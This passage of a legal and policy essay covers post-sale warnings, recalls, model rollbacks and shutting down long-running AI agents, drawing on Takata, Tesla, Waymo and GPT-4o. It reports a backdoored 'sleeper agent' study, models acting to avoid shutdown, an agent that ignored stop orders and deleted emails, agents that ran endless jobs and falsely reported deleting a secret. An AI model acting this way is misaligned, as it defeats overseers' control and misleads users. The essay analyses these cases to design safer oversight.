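The fear of lawsuits that Ramakrishnan describes among companies is partly justified, because in an American case the victim's lawyers can usually demand to see any warning in the company's files. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI staff, including legal advisers, had resisted widening an investigation into its agents' behaviour. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

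Under the German duty, failing to look for problems can itself be careless, which removes part of the incentive not to look. Reporting is also less risky than it may seem, because the European Commission has made clear that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Failing to report can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

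Companies still have some incentive not to monitor their products, because it is harder to prove that a company should have looked for a flaw than to show that it ignored a warning. Suppose two developers sell agents with the same flaw. One collects fifty ambiguous warnings and misjudges them, and the other collects none. The first may well look worse to a jury, although only it had any chance of catching the flaw.

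Lawmakers could reduce this unfairness by requiring every developer of agents that can injure people to do the same minimum of monitoring, so that a company's lack of records would count against it. They could also shield developers from fines for near misses they report promptly, without limiting what the developers owe to victims. American pilots already have similar protection. If they report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days, they can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but an injured passenger can still sue.

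General Motors paid $900 million to settle the criminal case and nearly $600 million through the victims' fund, on top of the cost of the recall. If its engineers had connected the stalling with the airbags in 2005, there would have been far fewer cars to repair, and many of the people who died might have lived.

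## Warnings, recalls and remote repairs

A company that finds a danger in something it has already sold can warn the owners, repair the product or take it back. American courts often make companies pay for failing to warn, but seldom for failing to recall.

### The duty to warn after a sale

The American Law Institute set out both rules in its 1998 Restatement of product liability. Under section 10, a seller is liable for an injury if a reasonable seller would have sent a warning after the sale and this one did not. A reasonable seller would send one when all four of these conditions hold:

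1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The duty to warn after a sale can arise even if the product was not defective when it was sold. Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties* explains that a company that sends a perfect warning may still have to pay for having sold a defective product.

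Supporters of the duty point out that manufacturers learn about defects after the sale and are in the best position to tell owners. Opponents reply that owners are hard to trace when a product often changes hands, according to the law firm Wilson Elser (2016). The duty also has no end date, and Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes commentators who call post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". It describes the four conditions as an attempt to clarify when the duty applies. Iowa judges must tell jurors to weigh these factors, rather than just ask whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably, according to LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*.

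Other states have refused to go this far. Illinois recognises neither a duty to warn after sale nor a duty to recall, according to Bexis (2024), who writes from the manufacturers' side. In Pennsylvania, DeSantis v Frick (1999) concerned a refrigeration system from 1964. The claimant argued that it became defective some twenty years later, when the manufacturer did not tell the owner about a newly recommended part. The court declined to adopt section 10. Accepting the argument might have required manufacturers to write to old customers about every improvement.

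Where a duty to warn after the sale exists, it may help victims whose other claims have expired. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), a Minnesota case about a ventilator's motor, the trial judge thought a ten-year repose period barred every claim except the claim for failure to warn after the sale. The state's supreme court then held that this motor's manufacturer had no such duty, so the exception did not help the claimant.

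In the hospital example, the developer that hosts the purchasing agent would meet most of the four conditions by early 2029. It has heard of mix-ups at other hospitals, it has a list of its customers, and an email costs almost nothing. The third condition is harder to meet, because the administrator who would have read the email left in January 2028. If the developer can see that nobody has opened its messages for a year, it should probably call the hospital.

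### Why there is no general duty to recall

Under section 11, a seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall or the seller starts one voluntarily. In either case, the victim must also show that the seller carried out the recall carelessly or, where there was an order, unreasonably failed to act.

The rule exists mainly because recalls are expensive. Every safer model could prompt claims that the manufacturer should have recalled the older ones, and a regulator can compare costs and benefits across a whole industry better than a jury hearing one injured person's case. If a product was defective from the start, a recall claim may also add little to a claim over the original sale. Bexis quotes a court's remark that the claimant wanted the product recalled for the same reasons that the company should never have sold it. A recall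 claim adds more when the product became dangerous later, or when the time limit on the original claim has run out.

The main criticism of section 11 is that it can reward doing nothing. Suppose two companies discover the same fault in their ladders, and no regulator intervenes. One company ignores it. The other starts a recall but carelessly loses half its customers' addresses. Only the second can be liable under section 11, although it protected half its customers. The rule's defenders can answer that companies often recall products voluntarily to avoid an official order, so a careless recall may prevent a better one. That justifies holding the second company to a proper standard but not excusing the first.

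The argument from cost is particularly weak for a hosted agent, because its developer might add the missing check in an afternoon, whereas retrieving a million ladders could bankrupt a company. The patient's lawyer could also argue that section 11 does not fit the case, because the developer did more than sell the agent and was still running it when it ordered the gloves.

### The Takata airbags

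Federal law requires car manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects and repair the defects without charge, so they have less freedom than section 11 suggests. Much harm can remain despite these requirements, as the industry's largest recall shows.

Takata, a Japanese supplier, filled its airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, a cheap propellant that burns in a crash to produce the gas that fills the bag. *More Takata airbags are being recalled* explains that ammonium nitrate can degrade over time in humid conditions and then burn too quickly. Years of warm days and cooler nights make this worse, because the propellant expands and shrinks until it becomes porous and more of its surface burns at once. The pressure can then burst the metal housing and throw fragments at the people in the car. The *Takata Recall Spotlight*, published by the American car safety regulator NHTSA, attributes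 the explosions to long exposure to heat and humidity, so an inflator that passed every test when new could kill a driver ten years later.

The regulator and the manufacturers kept adding cars to the recall, so the published completion rates count different things.

| Date | What the figure counts | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 23.4 million inflators then under recall | 22.5% |
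| December 2016 | 69 million inflators due for recall eventually | About 18% |
| May 2018 | 20 million vehicles in the most urgent groups | 65% |
| January 2021 | 67 million inflators under recall | About 75%, including those otherwise accounted for |

The 2016 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Automakers need to expedite Takata air bag recalls affecting 42 million cars* (2016). It looks like a step backwards only because the total had grown so much. The 2018 figure, from Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Wants to Meet with Automakers about Missing Takata Recall Deadline* (2018), means that about 7 million of the most urgent vehicles were still unrepaired after a December 2017 deadline.

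Confirmed American deaths from Takata air bags rose from 11 in December 2016 to 18 in January 2021, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). The count had reached at least 28 by 2024. In 2018, Ratchet+Wrench put the worldwide total at 22 or more.

Some owners ignored the recall letters, but others had their cars repaired and were still in danger. According to *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs*, mechanics had replaced the inflators in some cars with similar Takata ones, so the manufacturers had to recall those cars again.

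Low completion rates can be raised. NHTSA reported that the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning rose from 6% to 82% in ten months of 2018, and for the most dangerous older Hondas it reached 96%. Owners seem to respond much better to a blunt instruction about an urgent danger than to a routine letter, though manufacturers also gave the riskiest cars priority for parts.

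### The harm an incomplete recall leaves behind

A simple formula estimates how many injuries to expect from products that a recall misses:

residual harm = units × share unrepaired × yearly hazard × years

The yearly hazard is the chance that one unrepaired unit injures somebody in a year. Suppose a company recalls 1,000,000 inflators and 25% remain unrepaired. If each of those has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone each year, and they stay on the road for four years, the expected number of injuries is:

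1,000,000 × 0.25 × 1/100,000 × 4 = 10

The formula holds the hazard constant, but the danger from Takata's inflators grew as they aged. If the hazard rose from 1 in 100,000 in the first year to 2, 3 and then 4 in 100,000 over the next three years, the same unrepaired inflators would cause 25 injuries. The cars a recall misses may also be more dangerous than average, because older cars tend to have had several owners and are harder to trace.

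The speed of repairs matters as well as the final completion rate. Suppose the company takes four years to bring the unrepaired share down steadily from 100% to 25%. On average, 62.5% of the inflators are unrepaired during those years, so at the original hazard they cause 25 injuries. If the company had repaired the same 75% in the first week, there would have been about ten injuries over the same four years.

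### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Remote updates can repair a product almost that fast. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The regulator, NHTSA, had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Tesla sent the cars new software with larger warnings, stricter attention checks and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the road.

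NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that about 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024, and 98.6% by the middle of 2025. Nobody had to visit a garage, so the old objection about the cost of tracing owners hardly applies.

But an update can be installed without removing the danger. The regulator opened an inquiry into the repair in April 2024 and gave its reasons in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could not detect any effect of the update on when the warnings began. One new feature was meant to make it clearer that automatic steering had switched off, but the owner had to turn it on in a menu, and a driver could turn it off again while driving. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024)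 that he struggled to believe much analysis had gone into proving that the changes would improve safety.

The camera test is stronger evidence than the 20 crashes, because it compares the same warning before and after the repair. The regulator's crash count was preliminary and did not account for how far the cars had driven, so it does not show that the repair failed. The regulator noted that Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks. A later update can weaken a software repair without the owner noticing, whereas a new metal part normally stays as the mechanic fitted it.

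The residual-harm formula needs another term for repairs like this. If *u* is the share of units without the repair and *e* is the fraction of the hazard that the repair removes, the effective unrepaired share is:

*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *e*)

Suppose 98.6% of a million cars receive an update that removes only half the hazard. The remaining hazard is the same as if about 51% of the cars had received no repair (0.014 + 0.986 × 0.5). At the earlier hazard rate, that means about 20 injuries over four years, twice as many as if a perfect repair had reached only 75% of the cars. A regulator therefore needs to know how much of the hazard an update removes, as well as its installation rate.

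### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has even more control than Tesla because it owns all its cars. It doesn't need to trace customers and can install a repair as soon as it has one. Its record shows which problems remain even with that much control.

A remote update can itself create a danger. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing, because the software treated the car as blocking the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. Waymo had corrected all the affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks later, and knew of no collisions. But in November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the correction had worked, because most of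 the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

In spring 2026 Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. New software reached every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Yet eleven more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The later incidents may have had a different cause, but they posed the same danger to road workers.

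On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned intersections where a police officer directs traffic, and Waymo had already completed the update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and had no repair when Waymo issued it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). There was still no repair on 30 November, but Waymo had taken its cars off freeways. It had similarly restricted them in bad weather during an earlier recall over flooded roads, which NHTSA also recorded as lacking a final remedy.

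Taking away the dangerous task is sensible when nobody yet understands the fault. The purchasing agent's developer could likewise switch off substitutions on the day it heard about reused codes. So a company that can switch off a dangerous function cannot justify leaving it on just because its engineers are still working on the repair.

### What recalling a model means

For a hosted AI model, the closest equivalent to a recall is a rollback, in which the developer returns to an earlier version. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and could encourage their anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April. The rollback started the next day and took about 24 hours. OpenAI later explained that some of its testers had felt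 something was slightly wrong before the release, but that it went ahead because its measurements and trials with users looked good.

OpenAI could restore the previous version of its model for every user within a day because everyone used the model on servers it controlled and it had kept that version. No car manufacturer could put an old part back in every car that quickly. A developer that deletes old versions to save storage gives up the option of rolling back. A rollback also brings back any faults the earlier version had, so the developer needs to know that they are less serious than the new version's.

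Restoring the old model cannot undo what users did on the new one's advice. For an agent this problem is larger, because the agent has taken actions itself. If a faulty model ordered latex gloves on Monday and the developer replaces it on Tuesday, the gloves still arrive on Wednesday. The developer would therefore need to do several things in order:

1. Switch off the dangerous permission for every agent.
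2. Use the logs to find out which agents ran the faulty version, and when.
3. Cancel or correct orders that have not yet reached a patient.
4. Check or remove what the faulty version wrote into each agent's memory.
5. Give the repaired version to a few hospitals before the rest.

Replacing a model mid-task can leave an order half changed, as an expiring login can, unless the old model recorded the remaining steps.

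### How a fault survives the repair

The memory check matters because the hospital's list of substitutes stays in place when the developer replaces the model. If a faulty model wrongly added forty items to the list, nothing obvious would mark them as errors for the new one. Restoring the memory from a backup helps only if the backup is older than the fault, and it also erases everything useful the agent recorded after the backup. Each entry should carry the date and the version of the model that wrote it, so that the developer can remove the forty items and keep the rest.

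A second hospital might also have copied the list to save time, or another agent might have used it as an example. The developer could repair the original and never learn about the copies.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular job. The new version usually keeps most of what the original learned, including its faults. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, but to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted this fault deliberately, so an accidental one may be easier to train away. Still, a company that has fine-tuned a faulty model should not assume that its own training repaired it.

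A replacement can also introduce a new fault, as Waymo's August update did, so a developer has to decide how long to test a repair. Suppose the present fault causes 30 incidents a day. An untested repair has a 10% chance of containing a new fault that would cause 600 incidents before anyone noticed, so releasing it would cause 60 on average. The present fault would also cause 60 incidents during two days of testing, so a longer test would do more harm than good even if it caught every new fault. But if the developer first switches off the dangerous permission and incidents fall to three a day, it can test for up to twenty days before 60 incidents occur.

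### Open weights cannot be called back

A developer that has published a model's weights can take down the download page, publish a corrected version and ask other websites to remove their copies, but anyone who has the original file can keep using it. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its widely used image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the platform Hugging Face, and users soon uploaded a copy there.

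The inputs to the residual-harm formula are hard to estimate for open-weight models. Tesla could tell the regulator exactly how many cars lacked its update. A model's publisher may know how many times people downloaded it, but one download can lead to a thousand running copies or to none, so the publisher knows neither how many copies are running nor what share remains unrepaired.

This also weakens the legal duty to warn, because section 10 applies only when the seller can identify the people at risk and reach them. Courts could still ask whether a careful company would have set up a way to reach its users before publishing the weights. A mailing list for security notices is cheap and would reach at least the hospitals that want to hear about faults.

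On the other hand, nobody can force a bad update on a hospital that runs its own copy of a model, and a hospital with competent engineers may repair a fault before the original developer does. A hospital without such engineers still carries the risk of running its own copy but can't make those repairs, and it may not even know which model its purchasing software contains.

### The European duties to correct and support

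Article 20 of the EU's AI Act comes much closer to a duty to recall than section 11 does. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Withdrawing a system keeps it from new customers, while recalling it means having it returned, taken out of service or disabled. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

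A provider therefore cannot wait for an official order, though in America it often can. But the EU has postponed Article 20, and the article probably would not cover the hospital's purchasing agent anyway. The words "as appropriate" also leave a lot to judgment. A provider that hosts its system can disable it the same day, but one that has handed over copies may be able to do little more than send a warning and a corrected version.

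The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to handle security weaknesses throughout a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. The period must last at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Manufacturers must tell buyers the month and year it ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later.

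These duties apply from 11 December 2027. A product released before then, such as the hospital's agent, released in January 2027, is exempt unless somebody substantially modifies it after that date. The act concerns security, so it would require a repair for a flaw that let a criminal alter the glove list, but probably not for a list that had gone out of date. An agent that customers use only through a website may fall outside the act.

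A developer can remain liable after support ends. Suppose it releases a covered agent in January 2028 and supports it until January 2033. Under the product liability directive, victims can generally claim until January 2038. If the developer could still send updates after support ended, it could be liable for an injury caused by a missing update during those last five years.

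## Shutting down a long-running agent

A developer that ends support for an agent can leave it running without repairs or shut it down. Shutting it down removes the danger only if all of the agent's activity stops. A long-running agent can leave behind scheduled jobs that keep running, passwords that still work and unfinished orders that still go through.

### Pausing, revoking, terminating and retiring

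People may say they have "turned off" an agent after any of four actions, and each leaves something in place.

| Action | What it does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stops the agent from acting for a while | Everything, so that it can resume |
| Revoking permissions | Makes other systems refuse some or all of its requests | The running program, its memory and its schedule |
| Terminating | Ends the running program | The schedule, credentials and memory, which can bring the agent back |
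| Retiring | Removes the agent permanently and hands its work to someone else | Records of what it did |

Under common law, withdrawing an agent's authority ends the agency relationship, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. A hospital's human buyer will normally stop ordering when told that their authority has ended, but a program may keep trying its old login or use another one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent may keep its registration and its trusted connections to other systems after somebody revokes its access. It recommends treating an agent's retirement like an employee's departure, with a fixed procedure for removing the agent from every access list and handing over whatever it managed.

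*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends marking each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, partly so that nobody destroys its audit records when revoking its access.

### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, struggled to stop an agent that was deleting her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Hers ran on a Mac mini and had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to TechBriefly (2026).

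Yue then connected it to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she approved, but it started deleting messages anyway. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then sent three differently worded orders to stop over the next three minutes. The agent carried on, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes by hand. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

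The real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenClaw then compressed the earlier conversation and lost Yue's instruction to wait. Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" command, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The command apparently works only if the message contains nothing else, and Yue's messages all contained other words. People in an emergency are unlikely to remember the exact wording.

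Yue called it a rookie mistake, but the limit also belonged in the agent's permissions rather than in her instruction. If the agent had been given read-only access to her email, the mail server would have refused the deletions even after the agent lost the instruction.

### Short requests that never ended

Yue at least knew that her agent was still working. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, found that a short request can start work that continues long after anyone needs it. They ran OpenClaw agents around the clock on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. In one experiment, someone who did not own the agents tried four times to start an endless loop:

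- Asked to watch its files until nothing changed, an agent finished by itself after about three minutes.
- Asked to keep checking a file that each check would alter, the agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
- Asked to compare notes on their projects, two agents talked for about six minutes, and then one of them ended the conversation.
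- Asked to reply to each other's messages, the two agents did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). One also created a scheduled job to look for new messages indefinitely.

At $10 per million tokens, the nine-day conversation's 60,000 tokens would have cost 60 cents, so neither a monthly bill nor a spending limit would have drawn attention to it. The researchers were looking for failures and did not estimate how often they happen. Bugs in OpenClaw often kept scheduled jobs from starting during the study. As such software improves, forgotten jobs will run more reliably too.

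### A full shutdown in seven steps

ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) describes tests in which some models acted to avoid being turned off. A shutdown should therefore work without the agent's cooperation.

Ordinary software faults can also cause a stop command to fail. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that their controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out did not reliably prevent further actions. *Airlock* (2026) points out that under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

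An agent's work can continue after the agent has shut down. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case where a controller cancels a task, revokes its login and sees the program close, but another service still carries out a request it had already accepted. They propose first withdrawing the agent's authority, then accounting for everything that began under that authority.

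Suppose the hospital discovers its forgotten purchasing agent in late May 2029, when the agent has just ordered the latex gloves but they have not arrived. A full shutdown would go in this order:

1. Cut the credentials. The hospital asks every supplier to reject the agent's login, and closes its email account and its access to the cloud host. This comes first because it works from outside, whatever the agent's own software does. Otherwise the agent could place more orders while people work through the rest of the list.
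2. Cancel the scheduled jobs. If the weekly schedule survives, it will start the agent again after somebody stops it. An agent that still had its credentials might also recreate a schedule that someone had cancelled.
3. Stop the running processes. With no schedule to restart them, they should stay stopped.
4. Find copies and delegated tasks. The agent may have asked a second agent to compare prices and given it a separate login. The search is easier once the original agent can't create any more of these.
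5. Settle commitments to third parties. A member of staff cancels the latex gloves, pays for the goods the hospital is keeping and orders whatever the wards still need. This follows the search because any of the delegated tasks may have placed orders too.
6. Keep the logs. Someone saves the agent's memory, its order history and the dates of each model version before anyone deletes anything.
7. Verify that nothing still acts. The hospital asks the suppliers whether the old login has tried to order anything, and keeps watching for at least one full cycle of the longest schedule. A monthly job therefore takes at least a month to rule out.

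The order can bend in an emergency. If the latex gloves are due tomorrow, somebody should telephone the supplier immediately.

Revoking an agent's credentials works best when the service that receives its orders enforces the revocation. Zhu and Wang ran small tests without real outside services. In the three runs that only cancelled the task or only withdrew authority centrally, an already scheduled action still went through. The action failed when the receiving service had also been set to refuse it.

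The logs should be saved before the clean-up because they show how the fault spread. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating the faulty material and recording where it came from before deleting it, so that the repair does not erase the evidence. If the hospital is in Germany, a patient could have until January 2037 to claim under the product liability rules, and deleting the logs in 2029 could weaken either side's case.

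The agent's own report is not enough for the final check. In another experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent reported that it had deleted a secret, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Zhu and Wang allow three results: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. If one supplier never replies, the result stays indeterminate however long the hospital waits.

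Few developers explain publicly how to undo what an agent has done. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including research papers, and found only two that clearly described recovery or rollback. Some of the systems may have controls that the documents leave out.

### When stopping becomes a duty

Stopping an agent can hurt people too, so a developer has to compare the harm it expects from running on with the harm it expects from stopping. If *p* is the chance that a reported fault is real, *r* is the number of injuries a day it would cause, and *d* is the number of days until a repair is ready, then:

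expected harm from running on = *p* × *r* × *d*

Suppose 500 hospitals use the purchasing agent, and two of them report wrong substitutions. The developer thinks there is an even chance that the fault affects the others. If it does, the developer expects one serious injury every 20 days across all the hospitals, or 0.05 per day. A repair will take ten days. Leaving the agent running during the repair would therefore cause an expected 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.25 serious injuries.

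If the developer stops every agent without warning, staff have to order by hand. Suppose each hospital has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shortage that seriously injures a patient. Across 500 hospitals, the expected number of injuries is 0.5, twice as many as if the agents keep running. But the developer could switch off only substitution and let the usual orders continue. If this removes the danger from the fault and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury at each hospital, the expected number falls to 0.05.

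| Choice | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|
| Run on until the repair | 0.25 |
| Stop every agent at once | 0.5 |
| Switch off substitution only | 0.05 |

A developer has a duty to stop an agent when leaving it running would probably do more harm than the least harmful way of stopping it. In this example, the developer must switch off substitution but should not stop the agents completely. If it couldn't switch off substitution separately and the repair would take 30 days, leaving the agents running would cause 0.75 injuries. Even a sudden full stop would then be better, assuming that most of the harm from stopping comes in the first few days, before hospitals reorganise. A developer that never built a partial stop can't use the harm from a full stop as an excuse, because it could have built the safer option before release.

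The numbers will usually be guesses, and developers are likely to guess in their own favour. Customers complain within minutes when a service stops, whereas the patients a running agent might injure don't yet know they are at risk. Negligence law lets a company consider what a precaution would cost, but saving a few days' revenue will rarely justify a serious injury.

A short pause can help when the developer doesn't know whether a fault is real. Pausing the purchasing agent overnight might delay a few orders until morning, while staff check the two complaints. An injury is permanent, so the developer should usually pause before confirming the fault when a pause would do little harm. Pausing an agent that adjusts patients' oxygen supply would be dangerous, because even a minute's interruption could kill someone.

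### What a developer owes people who depend on an agent

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o shows how strongly people can depend on a system that its developer considers obsolete. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but brought it back after users objected. On 29 January 2026, it gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could still be about 100,000 people.

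In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February. Among the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, and 42% wanted access to the model. About 12% asked for a fairer transition, with more notice, time to migrate or an adequate replacement. About 1% wanted compensation or some other specific remedy.

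These figures describe campaigners rather than typical users, since 6,270 accounts wrote all the posts. An AI model sorted the posts into categories, and Wu has so far published only preliminary checks of its accuracy.

Users depended on GPT-4o in different ways. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied 1,482 posts about the first removal and found that 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model. Others had built their work around it, and some paying customers objected to losing a say in which tools they used. Someone who uses a model to draft legal letters needs time to test another one, while a person who talks to it every evening may mainly need an honest warning and a chance to save old conversations.

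None of this obliges a company to run a model forever. Keeping old models running costs money, and GPT-4o had a history of flattering users excessively. But 15 days is a short time for someone to rebuild a year's work, and OpenAI acknowledged after the first removal that some users had needed longer. Organisations had more time, because they could switch on some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

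OpenAI also announced no changes at that time for developers who reached its models through their own software. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI stopped offering these developers the version that had followed ChatGPT's updates, and that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. A model offered under the same name may therefore lack what people relied on.

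Customers should get about as much notice of a planned retirement as they need to replace what the agent does. If the hospital needs three months to choose and test another purchasing system, two weeks' notice would leave its patients at risk. The handover should include the open orders, each ward's usual supplies, the list of substitutes with doubtful entries marked, and the name of the person taking over.

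A dangerous agent may have to be shut down with only an hour's notice. The developer then owes the hospital more practical help, such as an immediate list of unfinished orders and staff who can answer the telephone. The hospital's patients also depend on the agent, though most have never heard of it, so the hospital has to keep their supplies coming by other means. It needs to plan for this before any emergency, because even an agent that nobody watches may be placing all the hospital's orders for basic supplies such as gloves.

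### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". For a purchasing agent, a safe state would presumably mean that no orders are left half-changed, and a stop command that depends on the agent retaining its instructions would hardly be enough.

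Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system but does not specify when anyone must do so. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to suspend such a system when they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 gives the control to whoever oversees the system in use, normally the deployer's staff, so it does not require the developer to keep a remote stop. The act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, will not apply before December 2027, and Article 14 probably would not cover the purchasing agent.

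The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, and that they decide in advance who is responsible for deactivating a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. The framework is voluntary, but a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful company does.

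Decommissioning an agent may require more than shutting down its software. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that a retired system can keep influencing people's decisions. For instance, a nurse might go on using a printed copy of the agent's glove list for years.

California came close to requiring developers to be able to shut down their largest models. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have made developers build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. They would also have had to write down the conditions for using it, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative the developer controlled, so the clause did not cover copies on other people's computers. Before shutting a model down, the developer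 would have had to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, so the veto is little evidence about the merits of the shutdown clause. A court could have used written shutdown conditions to judge whether a company that kept a dangerous model running had broken its own rules.

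### The danger of a remote stop

A company that can stop every hospital's agent could also do so by mistake, or to pressure a hospital in a billing dispute, much as lenders described by Crootof disabled borrowers' cars. A criminal who stole the right employee's password could also stop the agents. These risks are a serious objection to making developers keep a remote stop, and the objection grows stronger as more people depend on the agents.

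Owners can easily misjudge when to shut down an agent. In an accident before Shapira and colleagues' looping experiment, an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one of them down. A person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages, so there was no endless loop.

Someone with no authority may also try to stop an agent. In another case from the same study, a researcher who did not own an agent was upset that it had published researchers' names without permission. Under pressure, the agent agreed to delete information from its memory and then to leave the chat server. It also stopped helping other users. After more than an hour, its owner told it to stay, and it agreed at once. A stop control should therefore check who is giving the order, and an angry message to the agent should not count as a stop order.

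Automatic shutdown systems can make mistakes faster than people can. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a claim by the chip company NVIDIA that its monitoring hardware can isolate an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area. That speed is valuable when an agent really is trying to escape. But if the error-prone monitor in the earlier example had stopped an agent at every alarm, it would have stopped about 37 harmless agents for each harmful one.

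Shutting down one agent can also stop others that are still needed. Suppose two hospitals share an agent that compares prices, and one of them shuts down its own purchasing agent. If the shutdown ends everything the purchasing agent ever used, the second hospital loses its price comparisons. If it covers only the first hospital's computers, it may miss tasks running elsewhere. *VERA* (2026) proposes cutting off only agents that have no other valid source of authority. Zhu and Wang add that the shared agent should continue only after someone has formally moved its remaining work to the second hospital's authority. Otherwise it might finish the first hospital's orders under the second hospital's name.

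*Law at the Speed of AI* also suggests that the developer and the customer agree on notice periods, and on time to fix a problem, before any dispute arises. When a full stop would cause large losses, it suggests that the developer could narrow what the agent may do instead. Recording who ordered each stop and why would also help, as would giving customers a quick way to challenge a stop.

Too many safeguards on stopping an agent could make a stop useless, as when two managers have to approve it at three in the morning. The rules can be looser for actions that are easy to reverse. One trained employee on duty could be allowed to pause an agent or switch off a dangerous permission, as long as a second person reviews the decision within a few hours. Permanently deleting an agent's memory should need approval from both the developer and the hospital, because neither can undo it.

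## Mines, products and agents with no responsible owner

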